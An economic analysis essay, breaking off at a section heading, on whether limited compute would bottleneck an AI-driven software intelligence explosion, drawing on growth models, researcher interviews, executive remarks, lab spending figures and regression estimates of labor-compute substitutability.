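The CES formula describes how labor and compute combine at one moment. A software intelligence explosion depends on what happens over time, as better algorithms change both inputs. One way to represent this is to drop the CES formula and put the inputs directly into a growth equation of the kind associated with the economist Charles Jones:

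dA/dt = θ × A^φ × (A^δ × K)^a × (A^g × L)^b

A and φ have the same meaning as before. K is now the stock of chips for experiments, and L is the stock of chips that run AI researchers. The exponents a and b set how much each input counts. The new parameters are δ, which measures how far better algorithms stretch each experimental chip, and g, which measures how much they improve the AI researchers. When both stocks of chips are fixed, the equation becomes:

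dA/dt = constant × A^(φ + aδ + bg)

Progress becomes explosive if the final exponent is greater than 1.

Figures from Ho and Whitfill, who wrote an Epoch AI essay on the evidence for such explosions, show how much depends on δ. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency in language models grew threefold. They give compute a weight of about two-thirds in research input. These numbers imply a return to research, r, of about 0.96. Explosive growth then requires:

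r × (⅔δ + ⅓g) > 1

If better algorithms make AI researchers proportionally more productive but do nothing for experiments, g is 1 and δ is 0. The left side is then 0.32, and the acceleration fades. If better algorithms also increase effective experimental compute by the same proportion, δ is 1 and the left side is 0.96, almost at the threshold. The near-frontier view amounts to setting δ to 0, because the largest training runs benefit from better algorithms as much as the tests do.

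Better taste could raise g above 1, since each improvement in algorithms might make AI researchers smarter as well as reduce the compute needed to run them. With δ at 0, however, g would have to exceed 3, meaning that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to make the AI workforce more than eight times as productive. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to have a lot of room to surpass human taste, but no one has measured improvement at that rate.

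The estimate of r is also uncertain. Ho and Whitfill get central values above 1, with wide ranges, when they measure research effort by counting published papers. The OpenAI figures leave out research by academics, which probably grew more slowly, and including it would raise r. But Ho and Whitfill also find that if only labor grows, a two-thirds weight on compute lowers all their central estimates below 1.

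Multiplying the two inputs, as the Jones-style equation does, also assumes that σ is 1. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the same assumption by combining labor and compute in Cobb-Douglas form inside a Jones equation. Using the CES formula with a low σ instead would bring back the ceiling on research input if δ were 0. But if δ and g were both 1, experiments and labor would grow in step, and σ would hardly matter.

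Neither choice accounts for the time experiments take. Ho and Whitfill point out that a standard Jones equation gives almost instant progress with enough researchers. In practice, researchers must wait for runs to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Davidson acknowledges that this constraint is separate from the number of chips and that Greenblatt's historical argument doesn't address it. He expects it to slow progress somewhat but doubts that it sets a low limit on it, because other sciences have never reached a point where more research effort was useless.

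To find out how far labor can replace compute, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing the improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether methods developed in small training runs still work in large ones, which would help show how close δ is to 1. The second test is expensive because checking a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

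## What AI researchers say holds them back

Until a lab runs experiments like those, researchers are the most direct source on what slows them down. Some have given anonymous interviews, and a few executives, mostly at OpenAI, have spoken publicly about chips.

### Nine hundred times the labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports the interviews closest to this question. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, equally skilled but thinking 30 times as fast. Research labor would increase 900-fold, while compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. The copies would run on extra chips. Each researcher considered how this would have changed a real project that had taken at least a month, then estimated how quickly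 the company could make several years' worth of normal AI progress.

Most of the five named the run time of experiments as the main constraint. One said chips were already limiting research, because there was a backlog of tasks to run. Another saw room to improve model designs, optimizers and training data, but said testing the changes would still take compute. All five still expected the extra labor to help. The study summarizes their estimates as a 2- to 20-fold increase in the overall pace of AI progress.

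In the CES formula, with equal weights and no penalty for parallel work, 900 times the labor doubles research input if σ is 0.5 and raises it 4.5-fold at 0.7, 10-fold at 0.83 and 20-fold at about 0.94. The researchers' range therefore includes both the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing and most of Davidson's favored range. The true σ for each estimate would be somewhat higher, since 30 copies of each person would duplicate some work. Part of AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which the copies couldn't speed up, so algorithmic progress would have to speed up by more than the overall estimate.

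The interviewers also asked how much workarounds would help. The first three in the table speed up only the experimental part of a project, while better allocation speeds up all of it.

| Researcher | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments | Better allocation of staff and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× over 3 years' progress, 3× over 30 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
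| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs | About the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× | 10–100× |
| 4 | 10× over 3 years' progress, about 3× over 10 | 2–5× | 2–5× | Very large | Little |
| 5 | 3× over 3 years' progress, 5–10× over 10 | 1.05× | 1.1–1.15× | 1.15–1.2× | 1.05× |

The top of the range comes from Researcher 3 alone, whose lowest figures for the four workarounds multiply to 400, far above their overall estimate of 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland had the same problem with their factors. Researcher 5's workarounds multiply to only about 1.5, but they expected progress to be at least three times as fast, so most of the gain would have to come from something else. These figures are guesses, and the researchers stressed how unsure they were.

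The researchers' reasons are more useful than their numbers. They said that bugs waste little time in large runs because researchers usually test the code at a smaller scale first. Small experiments are held up mostly by coding, so fast AI coders could run many more of them. But one researcher warned that some methods work only with larger models. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2.

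The researchers disagreed most about judgment and management. One thought good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, in which case better selection would help a lot. One said labs already use their chips efficiently, while another blamed poor communication and teams working on projects of doubtful value. The researchers also mentioned work that takes little compute, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrow task), which one considered limited more by talent than by chips.

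The interviewers found the five interviewees through their own professional networks and think they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The scenario also makes chips the obvious bottleneck, because in it labor grows 900-fold while the supply of chips stays on its old path. The interviews are therefore better evidence about what would limit a fully automated lab than about what limited labs in 2024.

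### Engineering, ideas and human time

Researchers answer differently when asked about their ordinary work. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) spoke to eight researchers from industry, nonprofit and academic labs. All eight said coding and debugging were important and could take a lot of time. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, a technique that lets a model skip many of the comparisons between pieces of text. Coming up with hypotheses seemed just as important but much quicker.

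Compute came up mainly as a possible obstacle to running AI agents. Owen asked about tasks and their automation, not about chips, so the eight researchers may still have been short of compute. Six of them predicted that an AI able to do his sample tasks, which included implementing sparse attention and fixing a difficult bug, would automate a substantial share of their working hours. Engineering of this kind was the main demand on researchers' time in 2024 but may no longer be, since agents have taken on much of it.

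*The Main Resource is the Human* (2023) reports on an older and much larger survey, which CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, conducted with more than 400 AI researchers in mid-2022. Here too, more researchers named talent than compute as a limit on which projects they pursued, and more said they would prioritize talent if they had more money. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, researchers rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of compute, but over three-quarters had problems getting enough compute when they revised projects.

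The survey covered the whole field, most of which is very unlike a frontier lab. Micah Musser, its lead author, called large language models "important but anomalous" and warned against basing policy on them alone. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough, which suggests that a survey of frontier labs alone would have ranked compute higher as a constraint.

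The most recent interview study includes more people from those labs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who agreed, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The group included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, and what could get in the way.

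Compute came up as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some who raised compute saw it as an engineering problem that labs would solve by building more, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth. In 15 interviews, researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that even producing ideas would be easy and that the main difficulty would be telling good ones from bad ones, which is also the difficulty behind the argument that compute limits progress.

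One scientist at a frontier company said instead that "one massive binding constraint, which is human time," will disappear once models can reliably judge their own answers. Another, who had left a frontier company, argued that labs should keep their best models for internal use, suggesting that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. That argument makes sense only if a lab still gains a lot from extra research labor.

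The counts show how often a subject came up, not how much it mattered. Field and colleagues didn't choose their sample at random, and one person devised the categories and sorted the answers into them. The question was also about obstacles to autonomous AI researchers, so someone who mentioned compute may have meant the chips needed to build or run such systems rather than the chips needed for experiments.

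### Executives on the shortage of chips

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a talk recorded in September 2025, *Leaked AI secrets at Anti Fund Summit*, that he could use three times as much compute immediately and ten times as much within about two weeks. He considered competition for compute and energy more important than competition for researchers, because researchers can't be productive without chips, no matter how good they are.

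In the same talk, Chen said that OpenAI had only 400 to 500 people in research and that he had deliberately kept the number down while the rest of the company doubled. Earlier that quarter he had told managers not to hire at all. His reasons were bureaucracy and quality, and he was also fighting Meta's attempts to recruit his senior staff. Limiting hiring while asking for ten times the chips does make the lab seem short of chips, but his account fits a lab that would still gain a lot from another excellent researcher, though little from an average one.

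In a December 2025 podcast interview, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, Chen described how the lab divides its compute. Every month or two, he and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet. Some get no compute, and researchers try to make backroom deals for chips. More of the compute goes to exploration than to training the final model. With 300 projects for about 500 people, OpenAI clearly has more proposals than it can test. It is harder to say whether it has more good ideas than it can test, because Chen added that some of his best researchers produce huge numbers of ideas, many of them bad.

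Chen also objected to ranking research above engineering. He said a lab can't use as many chips as OpenAI does unless engineers make the code fast and get the numerical details right. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), OpenAI's research leaders recalled software bugs that went unnoticed for months and invalidated experiments. They said that finding such a bug, or a mistaken assumption, could be a breakthrough in itself. During those months, the lab wasted computing time because it lacked the labor of careful checking.

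The *Inference Magazine* article *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* says that labs are short of experimental compute rather than researchers, citing a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called allocating chips "pain and suffering," and that chips were also scarce for researchers at Nvidia, which designs them. Nvidia could presumably give its researchers more chips by selling fewer, so scarcity inside a company partly reflects what the chips could earn elsewhere.

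A researcher's own shortage of compute is also a poor guide to whether the whole lab is short. In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, a fifth of the compute the company had secured. Half a dozen sources told Fortune (2024) that the team never got close to that amount and had to rely on a regular allocation that the company reassessed every quarter. Its members could truthfully have said that compute was holding them back, but the cause was OpenAI's decision about priorities. Giving the team more would have taken chips from other work without changing OpenAI's total.

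Executives see the total, but they have reasons to stress the shortage. Brockman leads OpenAI's building program. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to it by November 2025, when the company's revenue was reportedly about $13 billion a year. Investors are more likely to fund such a program if they believe that access to chips determines who wins. Some of the executives' statements also aren't about research. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*, Brockman said the world wouldn't have enough compute to meet demand, referring to the number of people using agents.

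Researchers may be biased the other way. When the 2022 survey asked what drives AI progress, 59 percent chose compute for the previous decade, but only 40 percent chose it for the next. More of them chose algorithms, which are what researchers produce, for the next decade, and CSET cautioned that self-interest might have played a part. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), the 25 interviewees attribute the labs' greater confidence in self-improving AI partly to companies' incentive to exaggerate and partly to believers being more likely to take jobs there. But people at the labs have also seen the progress firsthand, which is a reason to give their accounts more weight.

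An executive's wish for more chips, even if sincere, is almost no evidence of how well labor can substitute for compute. Suppose that labor and compute start in balance with equal weights. Tripling the chips then raises research input 1.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.7 and 1.9-fold if it is 2, so Chen would want them in either case. If labor instead grows 900-fold, research input rises only 4.5-fold when σ is 0.7 but 240-fold when σ is 2.

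Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers about doubling each input, but the answers would also reveal little about σ. Doubling labor raises research input by 38 percent if σ is 0.7 and by 46 percent if σ is 2, and no manager could reliably tell those apart. Questions about very large increases, like the one in the 2024 interviews, distinguish between values of σ much better, but to answer them researchers must imagine a lab that nobody has worked in.

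### Rehearsing with imaginary agents

Kwa (2026) describes running an exercise at METR in which a manager and two researchers spent two hours pretending that they had agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours. The best real agents at the time had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The players kept their actual priorities and worked through two simulated days, writing down each hour what they and their agents were doing. Kwa, as gamemaster, decided how well the agents did on tasks whose results are hard to check.

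Most participants estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they could with real agents, doing one to two weeks of work in two days. Kwa calculated that if a 17-fold longer time horizon triples speed, speed grows as roughly the 0.39 power of the time horizon. Each tenfold increase in the horizon would make the team about 2.5 times as fast. Kwa warned that participants' optimism about how much they would finish could have inflated the estimates.

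The players ran short of attention first. Agents carried out ideas almost as soon as someone had them, so the players spent their time reading results, checking work and deciding what to do next. On the second day, one researcher was fully occupied just understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Running several ideas at once meant the players didn't have to pick the best one, but it made the work harder to organize. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work, but only on tasks that suited them, such as improving a well-defined score.

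Kwa expects waiting to take up most of a future project. He sketched a METR paper that would take about 42 days but require only about eight hours of agent work, not counting the time spent running the tests. More chips might shorten the ten days of fine-tuning models and the five days of testing public ones, but they would not shorten the ten days of waiting for a lab to provide access to an unreleased model or the 14 days for the lab to review the findings.

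One player, Tom Cunningham, thought that agents could reduce some of the waiting by predicting what researchers are waiting for. An agent might guess a colleague's comments or a benchmark result, and the researcher could improve the work before requesting the actual comments or running the benchmark. Kwa similarly suggests saving time by starting long experiments before anyone knows whether the project will need them. Good predictions reduce the demand for compute by replacing some experiments with labor, while starting experiments early increases it.

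METR doesn't train frontier models, so its staff need fewer large experiments than a lab's researchers do. People also remained in charge during the game, and much of what slowed them would disappear if AI took over the reviewing and prioritizing too, though experiments would still take time. Kwa proposed a version of the game for AI research itself, which would be closer to the labs' situation. METR's later interviews with Anthropic staff, who had real agents to work with, are also closer.

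## What labs' spending shows about trading labor for compute

A lab with more money can hire researchers or rent chips. If it spends well, how it divides its budget reflects how much each helps, so spending is a useful check on what researchers and executives say. More figures have recently become public, partly because companies must disclose their costs before they sell shares on a stock exchange.

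### From budget shares to elasticities

Suppose a lab spends $700 million a year on chips for research and $300 million on research staff, and that 1 percent more of either would raise its research input by 0.5 percent. The extra chips would cost $7 million and the extra staff only $3 million, so the lab should move money from chips to hiring until each input's effect is proportional to its cost. A lab that is content with a 70:30 split must therefore think that 1 percent more chips would raise research input by 0.7 percent and 1 percent more staff would raise it by 0.3 percent.

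Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. Let R be research input (the F of earlier formulas), X the amount of one input and p its price. A lab that produces R as cheaply as possible buys each input up to the point where:

p = μ × ∂R/∂X

Here μ is the cost of one more unit of R. It must be the same for every input, or the lab could save money by switching between them. Multiplying both sides by X and dividing by total spending gives:

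share of spending = (∂R/∂X) × (X/R)

The right side is the input's elasticity, the percentage by which R rises when the lab uses 1 percent more of that input. The last step assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles R. This assumption is harmless because R is only an index, and any loss from parallel work can be counted when R is converted into algorithmic progress.

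The equality fails if the lab misjudges what helps, although Cunningham and colleagues point out that its spending still reflects what it believes. It also fails if the price of an input differs from the cost of getting a little more of it. If a lab has to raise everyone's pay to attract a few more good researchers, labor's share of spending understates labor's elasticity. If the lab can't get all the chips it wants at the going price, compute's share understates compute's elasticity. A fast-changing lab may also never reach its ideal split between labor and compute. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month.

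Even an accurate elasticity isn't enough to determine σ, the elasticity of substitution, because a 70 percent share for compute is consistent with any σ, given the right weight γ. Estimating σ requires data on how the shares change when relative prices do. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so labs have bought more of it per employee. If σ is 1, the larger quantity offsets the lower price and compute's share stays the same. If σ is above 1, labs switch so heavily to compute that its share rises, and if σ is below 1, its share falls.

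### Where the money goes

Epoch AI has collected spending figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese labs, disclosed theirs when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures come from press reports, which don't separate staff from other costs, so the table gives only bounds for them.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute's share of the two |
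|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 75% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 72% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | At most $2.9 billion | At least 59% |

Staff includes everyone on the payroll, even people who do no research, and R&D compute includes final training runs. Excluding those runs, compute's share is about 70 percent at both Chinese labs, close to the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave it. At that share, if σ is 1 and the labs spend efficiently, doubling compute alone would raise research input by about 62 percent, and doubling labor alone would raise it by about 23 percent.

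Some researchers give labor more weight than that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. A lab that believed this formula and could hire freely would spend 55 percent of its research budget on labor, a larger share than any company in the table spends. The difficulty of hiring could explain the gap. If hiring 1 percent more researchers of the same quality meant raising everyone's pay by nearly 2 percent, a lab would spend only 30 percent of its budget on labor even with a true labor elasticity of 0.55. Mark Chen's worry about bureaucracy at OpenAI suggests that growth has other drawbacks too. But he also wanted many more chips than he had, and a chip shortage would make compute's share of spending understate its importance.

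Part of labs' spending on chips now buys labor, because the chips run AI agents. In mid-September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of labs' R&D spending went to research inference compute. Two days later, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation as one of three measures meant to help the public track AI development. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven R&D used about 12 percent of Anthropic's AI R&D compute in the week of July 13 to 20.

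If that 12 percent is the cost of running agents, and compute is about 70 percent of Anthropic's research budget, agents account for about 8 percent of the budget. In that case, Anthropic was spending as if doubling the number of agents, without improving their quality, would raise research input by about 6 percent. The implied gain would be smaller if "AI-driven" also covers the experiments that agents launch. Smarter agents could be worth much more than additional ones.

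Final training runs also take only a small part of R&D compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about 10 percent of it went to the final runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether this was unusual. They took MiniMax's and Z.ai's R&D compute spending from their IPO documents. They then estimated the number of operations used to train each released model and converted it to dollars, using plausible ranges for chip rental prices and utilization.

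Final training runs accounted for 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo 02, which might have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share would be about 12 percent.

The rest includes some compute that isn't strictly experimental, because labs also generate synthetic training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu add that chips sit idle more during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to debug them, so experiments account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. Even so, all three companies spent at least three times as much on preparing for final runs as on the runs themselves.

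Compute spending is also growing faster than staff. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, and close to $10 billion from July to September 2026 alone. It puts OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. Epoch AI cites testimony by Greg Brockman that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. These totals include the cost of serving customers, but *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that this was less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026.

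If Anthropic's staff grew two- to threefold a year, as at other frontier labs, its pay per employee would have had to rise by at least a third every year for staff costs to keep up with compute spending. Compute's share of spending has therefore probably risen while the price of a computing operation has fallen, which points to a σ above 1. This inference assumes that labs are buying computing operations. If they instead need near-frontier experiments, the relevant price is that of an experiment, which has risen, and the same rise in compute's share points to a σ below 1.

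### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ both ways. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with one observation per company per year. Their tables report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25. For a lab that minimizes its costs, the CES formula implies:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

K is compute used for research, H is the number of employees, w is their average pay and r is the price of compute. If labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, compute per employee should rise by σ percent. Each company has its own constant in the equation, so lasting differences between labs don't affect the estimate of σ. The equation leaves out AI labor. Whitfill and Wu think this omission is reasonable through 2023 and borderline for 2024.

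Whitfill and Wu's data involved a lot of guesswork. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. For pay, they had financial statements from DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and from OpenAI for 2016 to 2018, and they filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they divided the rental rates of the chips each lab was probably using by the chips' speed.

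In this first version, σ came out at 2.58, which would make labor and compute easy to substitute. The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. A lab can run x × K/T of them, where T is its training compute and x is the multiplier for learning from smaller tests. Because each experiment becomes more expensive as training runs grow, the equation gains a term:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

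If σ is 1, the size of the frontier run doesn't affect how much research compute a lab buys per employee. If σ is zero, each employee needs a fixed number of experiments, so research compute per employee must grow in step with training compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers are useless without additional experiments, and explosive progress is implausible in their model.

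They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
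| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Something else, such as a general rise in researchers' productivity, could have raised both pay and compute per employee. For the last row, Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price changes that they could predict from local wages for skilled workers. This hardly changed the results, though the AI boom may itself have raised local wages.

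Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar, but one differs. With compute prices calculated another way, the first version gives 0.89, which is below 1 but not statistically distinguishable from it. The finding that labor and compute are easy substitutes therefore depends on how one measures the price of compute. The standard errors are also probably too small. They allow for correlated errors within each company, but this correction is unreliable with only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu also simulated the uncertainty in their data, the standard errors on the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42.

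### The missing research compute

The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year, so K is always T/3. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

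Putting T/3 into the second equation shows how serious this is. The 3 disappears into the constant, leaving:

ln T − ln H = constant + σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T

Training compute is now on both sides of the regression, and research compute has dropped out. The regression can only measure how headcount varied with relative prices among labs and years with similar training compute. Algebraically, the estimate of σ equals the coefficient on relative prices in a regression of headcount, with its sign reversed. The estimate of −0.10 therefore means that headcount was 0.1 percent higher for each 1 percent rise in pay relative to compute prices. That isn't surprising in a hiring boom, and it is little evidence of whether researchers can replace experiments.

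The assumption can also push the estimate of σ toward zero. Training compute in these data is the total for the models a lab released that year, so it can jump while headcount changes smoothly. Each jump raises both sides of the equation by the same amount, which pulls the coefficient on ln T toward 1. In the model that coefficient is 1 − σ, so a coefficient of 1 means σ is zero.

For example, suppose the first version is right and σ is 2.58. Suppose also that staff grows by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent rise in relative pay, and that unexplained swings in compute per employee have nine times the variance of unexplained swings in headcount, with the two unrelated. The second regression would then give an estimate of about −0.2, even though labor and compute were easy substitutes.

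Adding training compute to the equation lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to −0.10, but this isn't good evidence against the first version. Whitfill and Wu mention it as a reason for doubt because adding training compute to a correct equation shouldn't change the estimate. In this example, however, the first version is correct and the estimate still falls sharply.

The model also requires the coefficients on relative prices and training compute to add up to 1, which the regression doesn't impose. Imposing it, while keeping the assumption about research compute, gives:

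ln H = constant + σ × ln(rT/w)

Here rT/w is the cost of a full-sized training run, measured in average salaries. If staff grows two- to threefold a year, training compute grows 4.5-fold, and compute gets 30 percent cheaper relative to pay, σ is between about 0.6 and 1. This estimate is also unreliable, because it uses rough growth rates and still assumes a fixed number of experiments. But a result so far from zero suggests the evidence for near-perfect complements is very weak.

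The assumption undermines the first version too. If research compute is always a third of training compute, 2.58 measures how quickly final training runs grew relative to staff. Labs scaled up those runs mainly because bigger models worked better, and they might have done so even if researchers had no use for more experiments.

The one-third ratio also looks too low. It probably came from OpenAI's reported costs for 2024, which consisted of $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". Epoch AI notes that the meaning of these categories is unclear. If final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute, the rest was about nine times the compute used for final runs, a ratio 28 times the one Whitfill and Wu used. The rest was about three times the compute used for final runs at MiniMax and about seven times at Z.ai.

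However, an error in the assumed ratio of research to training compute would bias σ only if the error changed over time. If the true ratio had been nine in every year, the constant in each equation would absorb the difference. But if labs' ratio rose as compute got cheaper, both estimates of σ are too low, and they are too high if it fell.

If pay rose tenfold relative to compute prices over the sample, the ratio would have had to rise about 13-fold for a given amount of training compute to raise the near-frontier estimate from −0.10 to 1. OpenAI's ratio would have had to start at about 0.7 to reach 9 by 2024, but a young lab that runs many small tests and no large final run could easily have started with a higher one. Epoch AI's figures cover only one period for each company, so they can't show which way the ratio moved.

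### Labs with fewer chips

If researchers' skill can replace compute, labs with good researchers but little compute should be able to keep up, and some nearly do. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones.

If training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows about 2.4-fold in four months, so a lab four months behind still has about 40 percent of the leader's effective compute. Budgets can differ by much more. Denain and Wu put R&D compute spending over one year at $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax, about 1/23 and 1/35 of what OpenAI spent in 2024.

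Copying could explain most of such a gap. A follower can learn from publications and rumors, or study how a leading model behaves. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. A follower that could skip the leader's experiments and pay only for final runs would need about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget. Starting four months later would cut the cost by another factor of 1.4, because algorithms would have improved in the meantime. Together these would cut the cost about 14-fold, and building smaller models could account for the remaining factor of about two.

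Some labs also train their models on the answers of competitors' models, a practice called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Z.ai's GLM-5 often calls itself Claude, but Denain and Wu consider this weak evidence of distillation because the model could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

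If followers can skip experiments, they should spend more of their R&D compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax's 22.6 percent fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent and MiniMax's share excluding Hailuo are both close to OpenAI's share. Z.ai may have had to do nearly as much testing, relative to its size, as a frontier lab. It may also have spent the rest of its R&D compute on other things, such as synthetic data.

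Moonshot's work on Muon shows that ingenuity played some part. But a follower's success can't show how much ingenuity can make up for a lack of compute, because the leaders' experiments have already ruled out many bad ideas for everyone, so the follower benefits from the leaders' compute too. A lab with few chips that took the lead and kept it would be better evidence, since it would have nobody to copy. The open-weight labs are further behind in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI put their lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

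### Testing substitution inside a lab

A lab could measure σ directly by randomizing both labor and compute budgets across teams. Ho and Whitfill suggested varying compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labor too, but warn that this would be expensive. They suggest saving money by varying the number of AI agents instead of people. Agents would also make the test more informative, since a lab can give a team 50 times as many agents for a month but can't hire 50 times as many researchers.

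Large changes matter because σ has little effect while the inputs are close to balance. One useful design would cut a team's compute and find out how much additional labor it needs to progress as fast as before. The CES formula, with equal weights and no penalty for parallel work, gives these answers:

| σ | Labor needed with half the compute | Labor needed with a quarter of the compute |
|---|---|---|
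| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| 0.7 | 2.7× | 49× |
| 0.83 | 2.2× | 7× |
| 1 | 2× | 4× |
| 2 | 1.7× | 2.3× |

Halving a team's compute would hardly distinguish a σ of 0.83, Davidson's lower value, from a σ of 1, but cutting compute to a quarter would distinguish 0.7 from both. If a team with a quarter of the chips and ten times the agents kept up its old pace, a σ of 0.7 would be hard to defend.

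The results would still need careful interpretation. Teams in one lab share ideas, so a team with few chips could benefit from other teams' experiments. A few discoveries may account for most of the progress, in which case the lab would need many teams or a long trial to distinguish a real effect from luck. If the agents were short of good ideas, as METR's seemed to be in the NanoGPT experiment, the trial would show the limits of those agents and not of research labor in general. A single team's budget is unlikely to cover a near-frontier experiment, so the trial would mostly test the raw-compute version of σ.

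An even cheaper option is to ask managers Cunningham and colleagues' questions about doubling labor, compute or both. In principle, the three answers determine the whole formula. The answer for doubling both gives λ, which measures the penalty for parallel work, and the other two then give σ and the weight on compute. In practice, doubling is too small a change to estimate σ precisely. Managers could instead estimate how many more people or agents they would need to make up for losing three-quarters of their chips. They are more familiar with that situation than with a lab that has 900 times the labor, because projects lose chips to one another all the time.

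Those reallocations could serve as an experiment. Projects just above and below the cutoff for getting compute in OpenAI's regular ranking are probably about equally promising, so comparing their later progress would show what the chips added. Repeating the comparison separately for teams with many agents and teams with few would show whether labor makes up for a lack of chips.

If each lab published its experimental and training compute for every year, Whitfill and Wu could rerun their regressions without the one-third assumption. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures such as compute allocation, which could eventually provide these yearly figures for one lab.

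## What past algorithmic gains consisted of

Past efficiency gains are also evidence. If they came from a steady supply of new inventions, researchers' labor probably produced most of them. If they came from a few inventions that became more valuable as training runs grew, then some of the gains that appear to come from research came from buying chips. Better training data may also explain much of the gain.

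### Measuring progress by what compute can't explain

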